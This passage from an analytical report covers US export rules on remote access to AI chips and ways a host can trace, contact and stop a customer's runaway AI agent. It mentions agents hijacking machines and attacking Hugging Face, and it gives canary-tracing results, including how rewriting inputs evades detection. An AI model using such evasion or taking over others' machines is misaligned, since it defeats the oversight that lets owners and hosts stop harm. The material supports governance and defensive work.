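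The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 had called for the identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. Executive Order 14110 had called for the reports on AI training, which lost their basis when President Trump revoked that order. That revocation did not cover the 2021 order, but Commerce does not appear to have finalised any of the proposal.

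The identity checks had no minimum size and covered any service on which customers could run software they chose, which would probably include a sandbox. If the joinery were in Denmark and its platform in California, the platform would have needed the joinery's telephone number, although there might have been nobody in the office to answer it at three in the morning. Providers could also have sought an exemption by running a programme to detect and deter abuse of their machines, which would have given them a reason to look for misbehaviour as well as collect names.

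### Guidance and two bills

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in its last days. BIS also issued guidance on the remaining export rules, warning that chip sellers and cloud providers might need a licence if they knew that someone would use the chips to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an embargoed country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, the guidance also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. None of this required providers to check ordinary customers.

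Chinese companies were by then renting chips they could not lawfully buy. Since October 2023, BIS had restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not expressly stated whether this covered data centres that rented computing power to such an entity. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips while data centres in the region served customers in China.

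A January 2026 rule makes some sales of chips to China conditional on the recipient running "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

In the same month Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026) drafted a House bill that would have revived much of the 2024 proposal. American IaaS providers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and tell the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency if anyone associated with certain foreign entities was using their service. Commerce would have had 180 days to write the regulations. The duty to verify would have applied to every foreign customer, whatever they ran, even though the bill's title is about training AI models. The bill does not appear to have become law.

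Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would have let BIS control access to chips through the cloud. BIS had lobbied for it, and it had some support from both parties, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. The bill had still not become law when the firm wrote in mid-November, and BIS restricted remote access without it. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends in early January 2027.

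### Twelve million TPP

The November rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, on 19 November, while BIS was still collecting comments. It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to or for a listed company. The same applies to re-exporting them from one foreign country to another or transferring them within one.

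A company counts as listed if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries. The list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes China, Russia and Iran, but also Cambodia, Lebanon and Nicaragua.

TPP, or total processing performance, measures what a chip can do at its peak:

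TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so the formula counts it twice. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers, and 2 × 495 × 16 is about 15,800. The National Law Review uses the more exact figure of 15,832, which puts the threshold at 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

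| What a listed company can use | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox like the joinery's, with no AI chip | 0 | None |
| One H100 | 15,832 | 0.13% |
| One server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| 758 H100s | 12,000,656 | Just over 100% |
| Five racks of 72 Nvidia B200s, a newer chip | 12,960,000 | 108% |
| 1,000 H100s | 15,832,000 | 132% |

Unlike a FLOP total, which measures work done, TPP measures capacity, so a rented chip counts in full even if it sits idle. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 758 H100s would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. They would draw roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the level in the May 2025 guidance. WilmerHale call the TPP threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice that capacity each year without a licence.

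A company can't stay below the threshold by spreading its chips over several halls of the same operator, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each for the same Chinese customer would therefore need a licence. If the customer rented 400 chips from each of two unconnected operators, neither would seem to reach the threshold. It is unclear whether one operator must add together the chips it provides to separate listed customers.

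Computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as one that suggests products in an online shop, does not need a licence if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

The rule also requires a licence for shipping advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

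### Data centres inside the United States

The licence requirement does not cover a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia, although one passage of the rule's introduction mentions data centres "wherever located". The requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The National Law Review reaches the same conclusion, and adds that the note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center".

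A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this control, although sanctions or other export rules might still prevent it. The 2024 proposal and Gottheimer's bill would both have applied to that rental. The rule Commerce put into force does not, though it covers a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

The data centre's location matters more here than its operator's nationality. WilmerHale point out that there is no exception for data centres abroad run by American companies. It is less clear whether chips at an American site linked to a foreign one would count towards the total.

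### Checks two layers deep

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 100 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data centre in Johor. The data centre plans to rent all 800 chips to an AI company in Singapore. The checks would go roughly as follows.

1. The server maker asks the data centre how it screens its customers. It also asks whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls any of them, directly or indirectly. It keeps the answers so that it can give them to BIS.
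2. To be able to answer, the data centre has to find out who owns the Singapore company and where its ultimate parent is.
3. The data centre also has to ask what the Singapore company does with the chips. The rule's introduction extends the control to a customer that trains models for a listed company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one.
4. If the Singapore company is training a model for a firm in Shenzhen, the 800 chips come to about 12.7 million TPP, and the server maker needs a licence.
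5. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knows about a forbidden use, unless the maker resolves the doubt before shipping.
6. If the answers are satisfactory and the server maker ships without a licence, it has to warn the data centre that a later change of use may require one.

A data centre's owner or operator remains responsible after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. A separate article in the National Law Review (2026) explains that the owner or operator would then need the licence, even if it had never dealt with the original exporter.

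In the joinery's chain, hardly anyone knew about parties beyond its own contracts. Under the rule, the seller of a server has to learn about its customer's customers, and the data centre may have to learn about theirs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some operators to need new contract terms to get this information. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who the contractual customer is, who ultimately benefits from the computing, and where the ultimate parent is. A platform operator that had to answer those questions would need much better customer records than it needs today. Those records would cover ownership, but the rule does not appear to require an emergency contact.

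### What counts as knowledge

In export law, a company can "know" something without being certain of it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. Under the export regulations, officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it has or wilfully avoids learning more. BIS's general guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind".

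Suppose a salesman at the server maker hears that most of the Johor data centre's tenants come from Shenzhen, and tells his colleagues not to request the customer list because they might have to act on it. The company has no proof, but the decision not to ask is evidence against it. A wilful violation of export law is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Under the new presumption, BIS doesn't need to find such a salesman. A data centre's silence is enough to put the seller at risk, so the seller will want records even if nobody has heard any rumours. The EU's hosting exemption can create the opposite incentive, because a host can benefit from not looking.

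A seller can overcome the presumption by getting satisfactory answers, and the rule does not make clear how much information is "sufficient". A careful data centre deceived by a well-documented shell company could also fairly argue that it did not know. The rule only bars sellers and data centres from ignoring a forbidden use of the chips on behalf of a listed company, so a host that deliberately avoided learning that a customer's agent was crashing websites would not break it.

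### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to listed companies before 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculate the deadline as 17 February 2027, and stress that the data centre must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS will review applications case by case. A data centre that continues without a licence faces "future export restrictions".

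The rule doesn't expressly define "significant volume" in this provision. The natural reading is the 12 million threshold, which WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant. A data centre renting 700 H100s to a Chinese company would have to decide before February whether to rely on that reading.

### Can BIS regulate a rental?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale considers the new rule a significant exception to that advice. The firm also says it is unclear whether BIS has authority for all parts of the rule, and takes the agency's support for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute. BIS's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super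 Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as evidence of a split within the government.

BIS can reply that it is regulating chips and not services. Export law has long allowed BIS to restrict a shipment because of what the recipient will do with the goods, and already treats a change in their use within a foreign country as a transfer. Asking Congress for clearer powers doesn't prove that an agency has none. BIS's argument seems strong when a company is about to ship servers to Johor, but it is weaker when the servers are already there and the operator merely signs a rental contract with a new customer. The 90-day requirement is harder still to defend because, as WilmerHale observe, the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

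A court may never have to decide whether BIS can make most foreign operators comply, because an operator that expects to buy next year's chips has good reason to comply even if it doubts that BIS has that power.

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were illegal all along. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's position that the 2023 restriction on exports "for an entity" covered more than chips delivered to that entity. On this reading, it also covered exports to a data centre where a listed company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the restriction to report themselves.

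A rental can fall under the old restriction but not the new one, or the reverse. If a Chinese company rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, it has about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but the old restriction applies because the company is the main user. If it rents 800 of 10,000, it is above the new threshold but uses only 8% of the total, so only the new restriction applies. An operator therefore has to check both how much computing power a customer rents and what share of the data centre that represents.

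Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". The National Law Review is openly sarcastic about them. The words "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads them, but a company that relied on the earlier advice about cloud services would have a reasonable defence. BIS could also have told the industry how it read the words at any time since 2023.

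### Banks and other governments

Banks started questioning data centres within weeks. The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии из-за новых ограничений США*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks asking data-centre clients who uses their chips. Lenders also stopped work on a $480 million loan that would have paid for Nvidia chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Data centres may answer a bank faster than they would a regulator, because the bank can refuse to fund their next building.

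Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore doesn't enforce US export controls but doesn't want companies to use the country to get around them. Malaysia has gone further, advising data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister also plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These figures would help officials find large clusters but would not identify the tenants.

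China probably has the broadest identity checks. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to obtain users' real identities before providing a range of online services, and large Chinese cloud companies verify their customers' names. Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a similar general duty for cloud providers. However, the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires internet domain registries and registrars to keep a verified name, email address and telephone number for whoever registers a domain. The joinery's agent has no domain, because it only visits other people's websites.

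### If a Chinese company bought the joinery

Under the November rule, a change in the joinery's ownership would matter more than anything its agent did. If a furniture group in Shanghai bought the joinery, the joinery would immediately become a listed company, even though its twelve employees and its agent stayed the same.

Its sandbox would still have no AI chips, so the platform and its underlying cloud provider would have nothing to count. The model provider's position would be more complicated if it served the joinery from a data centre outside the United States, because it would now be providing a model to a listed company. It isn't obvious whether the joinery has "access" to only the few minutes of chip time its agent uses, which would be negligible, or to the whole shared cluster, which could easily exceed 758 H100s. A cautious data centre might ask the model provider for the ultimate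 parent of every business customer, including a joinery that spends a dollar or two a night.

If the joinery stayed in the family and the owner raised the agent's spending limit to $50,000 an order, no one would have to tell a host about the change. The rule would not have helped with the agents that attacked Hugging Face either, because OpenAI is an American company.

The November rule requires hosts abroad to find out who the customer is, where its parent company is, and sometimes whom it is working for, but not what the customer's agents are allowed to do or who can stop them. After the sale to Shanghai, the data centre's records might well include the address of the furniture group's head office, but they would still lack the mobile number of the director who can switch the agent off.

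## How else could a host learn who answers for an agent?

A host could get the director's mobile number without an export rule. The agent could carry an identifier that leads back to the joinery, or the joinery could register someone to answer for the agent. Either way, the companies in between would still need to agree on how to pass an alarm along at night.

### Identifiers that travel with the agent

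*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems IDs similar to an aircraft's tail number, which links the aircraft to its maintenance record and earlier incidents. An ID would contain a unique identifier and other information, such as who runs the system and what has gone wrong with it before. It would belong to an "instance", roughly one user's session, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently.

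In the basic version, the company that runs the AI system for its users issues the ID:

1. When a user starts a session, the company generates an identifier with one part for the system and one for the session.
2. The company signs the ID cryptographically, so that others can check who issued it.
3. The agent sends the ID with every request it makes to a website or other service.
4. The service checks the signature, and also checks that the ID belongs to the agent presenting it. (A stolen ID would still have a valid signature.)
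5. If the agent misbehaves, the service blocks it and reports the ID. The company can compare reports from several services, stop the session and tell the user.

If an agent divides its task among sub-agents, their IDs can point back to the original agent. Chan and colleagues give the example of scam calls made by several sub-agents. They admit that the police could often trace the calls through internet providers, so in that case IDs would mainly save time.

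Revoking an ID is less well worked out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an issuer should revoke a certificate, meaning a checked claim about an agent, and warns that claims about behaviour can go out of date as the agent runs. Agent certificates could work like website certificates, which expire after a fixed period and can be revoked sooner. Services that check IDs would then refuse an agent whose ID had been revoked, but the agent would keep running on the host's machine and could try services that don't check.

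The joinery's agent doesn't fit the basic version, because the joinery runs it on rented hardware. Chan and colleagues leave the practical details of that case for future work, but suggest Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of website certificates, as a possible model. Somebody would also have to confirm that the applicant was the joinery. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls this identity binding, which means verifying a person or company and then linking them to the agent or its actions. The name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, although it is unclear who should be allowed to ask for it.

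The host would learn little from this directly, because the agent would normally send its ID to the shop over an encrypted connection that the cloud provider carrying the traffic couldn't read. The provider would see the ID only if the shop copied it into a complaint. Even so, the ID would be much more useful than an IP address, which can change and which many sandboxes may share.

IDs also create risks for the people who use them. Websites could use IDs to track an agent across services, as advertisers track people with cookies, and attackers could use them to pick out valuable targets. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments, mainly with agents that make financial transactions or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, though perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. Such a limit would have protected the shop in the hinge incident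 even if nobody had looked up an ID.

An ID is of little use if other parties don't recognise it or the issuer is careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. One study found that sites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) asked industry how to identify agents, what they should be authorised to do, and how to record their actions so that nobody can later deny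 them. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency launched a broader programme on agents later that month.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference notice for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a talk by one of the paper's authors. But a concept paper is an early step, and the NIST centre that issued it produces example designs for businesses, not binding rules. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

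### Tracing an agent that has no identifier

A criminal won't attach an honest ID to an agent, and a careless owner may forget to attach one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracing such agents through the model provider. The provider can't see what an agent does, but it can log the text it receives under each customer's account.

On the night of the hinges, this would mean adding an invented reference code to the page that rejects the payment. The agent reads the page and passes the text to its model. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, then asks model providers to search their logs for the code within a short period. A provider that finds it can look up the account. Providers search their own logs, so the authority doesn't see other customers' text.

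Chocron and colleagues call the planted signal a canary. In their tests on conversations and hacking exercises, a simple search found every code when no software filtered the text first. Codes in web pages were harder to find, because agents often condense a page before sending it to the model. When a language model condensed the page, the eight best types of visible code each remained in the text more than 60% of the time.

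An owner who wants to hide can have software rewrite everything the agent reads, which removes exact codes. The authority can then plant properties that are harder to remove, such as a caller's mood or the style of a web page, and the provider can search for the combination. The table gives results with five planted properties. In the evasion test, the adversary knew every property the authority might plant, but not which five it had chosen, and rewrote every one it found.

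| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Sessions found, no evasion | Sessions found, with evasion | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even the false matches for conversations would be a problem for a large provider. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search period, about 150 innocent ones would match. Planting nine properties and requiring six would reduce that to about 20, but the provider would then find only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the matches as candidates for someone to review. They used synthetic conversations, saved web pages and exercises of their own, so performance on a provider's live logs is unknown.

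The hinge agent would be an easy case because it returns to the same page thousands of times, its owner has nothing to hide, and its model belongs to a commercial provider. It would be harder to find an authorised body that was available at the time and a provider willing to search at that body's request. The model provider, not the host, would then learn who answers for the agent, although the provider could call the joinery or stop responding to the agent's requests.

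None of this works if the owner runs the model on its own machines. Hugging Face couldn't rule that out in July, so it would not have known whether a search could succeed.

### Someone to answer the telephone

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a governance framework in January 2026 to get organisations to put people in charge of their agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans "meaningfully accountable", adding technical controls, and enabling users to take responsibility. The authority updated the framework in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

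The framework covers any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including one that uses another company's agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A joinery in Singapore would therefore have good reason to put its director in charge of the purchasing agent, but its platform couldn't assume it had.

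*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity have a designated human owner who bears "genuine accountability". To be useful to a host, that owner would also need to be reachable by phone and have the authority to stop the agent.

Organisations that hold blocks of IP addresses in Europe already have to list an email address for abuse complaints, and the regional registry checks at least once a year that it works. The shop's technician could find the cloud provider's mailbox by looking up the agent's IP address. The check shows that the mailbox can receive messages, but not that anyone reads them at night.

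Domain names have stricter rules. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates them, requires registrars (the companies that sell domain names) to have a phone number and email address that someone monitors day and night. A person with the power to act must review well-founded reports of illegal activity within 24 hours. This is close to what the shop needs, but these contacts are for police and similar authorities, and the shop's website could be down for a day before anyone had to review its report.

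Domain owners have even longer to respond. A registrar can suspend a domain if its owner ignores questions about the accuracy of the contact details for more than 15 days. Most owners' personal details have also disappeared from the public directory since 2018, when the EU's data-protection law took effect. A contact system for agents would probably meet the same privacy objections if it published the director's number, so it would be better for the platform to keep the number private and call the director itself.

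Contacting people through such records can work, at least when the matter isn't urgent. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric and colleagues, describes an experiment covering 150,000 machines vulnerable to the Heartbleed security flaw, which became public in 2014. Machines whose contacts were notified were nearly 50% more likely to be fixed than the others. But the experiment measured repairs over days, and a host dealing with a runaway agent needs an answer within minutes.

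### Who may order a stop?

Once a host reaches the right people, one of them needs the authority to stop the agent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends agreed procedures for escalating alarms, regular exercises, and protected channels through which AI developers' employees can report concerns.

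*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without a threshold. In exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 participants, senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers, participants spent time debating what they were facing, and they depended on whatever information the model's developer chose to share. These were small simulations, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how much time a threshold would save.

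Most of this work is about emergencies much larger than a crash at a hinge shop. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) deals with threats to US national security, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts catastrophic incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

Since the incidents of summer 2026, no host appears to have published a procedure for stopping a customer's agent. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains how the July attack worked and how the company investigated it, but doesn't establish who may switch off what.

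The table sketches a possible procedure for the joinery's chain, using invented times. The main idea is that a stop affecting more customers needs a decision from someone more senior.

| Action | Who may order it | When | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the sandbox's connection to the shop | The platform's engineer on duty | At once, if the platform's own records support the complaint | Nobody |
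| Pause the sandbox | The same engineer | If the block fails or the agent turns to another website | Nobody |
| Disconnect the virtual machine | The cloud provider's duty manager | If the platform hasn't responded within 15 minutes | The platform's other customers on that virtual machine |
| Switch off the physical machine | The duty manager and a second manager | If nothing else works and the harm is serious | Everyone using the machine |

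The engineer should check the records first, because a rival of the joinery could otherwise stop its purchasing by phoning in a false complaint. Blocking or pausing the sandbox is better than deleting it, since the joinery will need the session records to find out what went wrong. If the loop that calls the model runs at the model provider, the platform has to alert the provider too, or the agent may request another sandbox.

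Some agents are dangerous to stop. Pausing the purchasing agent until morning would do the joinery little harm, but pausing one that watches the temperature of a hospital's medicines could do more harm than the fault that prompted the pause. Owners would therefore need to tell the platform in advance whether a pause is safe.

Technicians wouldn't order stops under this procedure, but they need a way to raise a concern. A repair ticket could include a box that sends it straight to the duty manager, who would have to reply within a set time. This matters most for contractors, whose concerns might otherwise reach only their agency. They would also need an assurance that they wouldn't lose their jobs for raising a mistaken alarm in good faith. The safeguards Somani and colleagues recommend are for employees of AI developers, so a host would have to extend them to its own staff and contractors.

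### An illustration: the smallest useful record

Suppose at 3:10 the cloud provider's night desk traces the shop's complaint to one physical machine. The desk sends a technician a ticket with the machine's serial number, the time of the traffic and the shop's web address. The technician could unplug the machine, but that would also stop the dozens of other sandboxes running on it.

To link their records instead, the companies each need to record only what ran, when it ran, and whom to call about it.

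| Who keeps the record | What is running | When | Whom to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Virtual machine 418, on the machine in the ticket | From 1:52 | The platform's engineer on duty |
| Platform | Sandbox 7302, in virtual machine 418 | From 2:00 | The joinery's director, then her deputy |

The alarm would then travel as follows:

1. At 3:15 the technician marks the ticket as urgent. The provider's system finds the virtual machines that were on the computer at the time, and its network records show that only number 418 was contacting the shop.
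2. At 3:20 the night desk calls the platform and passes on the virtual machine's number, the time and the shop's address.
3. By 3:30 the platform's engineer has found the sandbox that was contacting the shop and blocked the connection.
4. The engineer calls the director, who doesn't answer, and reaches the deputy at 3:40.

That takes half an hour, which leaves time for a few more unanswered calls before the hour is up. Nobody has opened a file or read a prompt. The technician and the cloud provider haven't learned the joinery's name, and the shop only needs to know that the traffic has stopped and have a case number for any later claim. The cloud provider sees which website the agent visited, but it already carries that traffic.

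All three fields are necessary. Without the first, the engineer wouldn't know which sandbox to look for. Without the second, the record might lead her to whoever is using the machine now. Without the third, the ticket would wait in a mailbox until seven. The agent's purpose and spending limit would help the engineer judge the complaint, but the deputy can explain those once she is awake. The platform's standard contract could include permission to pause, with an extra field only for agents that are dangerous to stop.

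The software that starts virtual machines and sandboxes could fill in the first two fields automatically. The joinery would supply its telephone numbers once, when it opened the account. The main expense is keeping people on call, and a company of twelve people may not want to do that for an agent that costs a few dollars a night. It could instead run the agent only during office hours.

The alarm also gets through only if someone answers at each step in the chain. If the platform and the director each answer 90% of the time, independently of each other, it gets through 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time. An equally reliable deputy for the director raises this to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Each additional company in the chain would lower it again.

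A criminal could give a false number, and the platform would then have to stop the sandbox without the owner's help. If agents hijack somebody else's machine, as they did in July, the record identifies the wrong party, although that party could at least close the address the agents used to get in.
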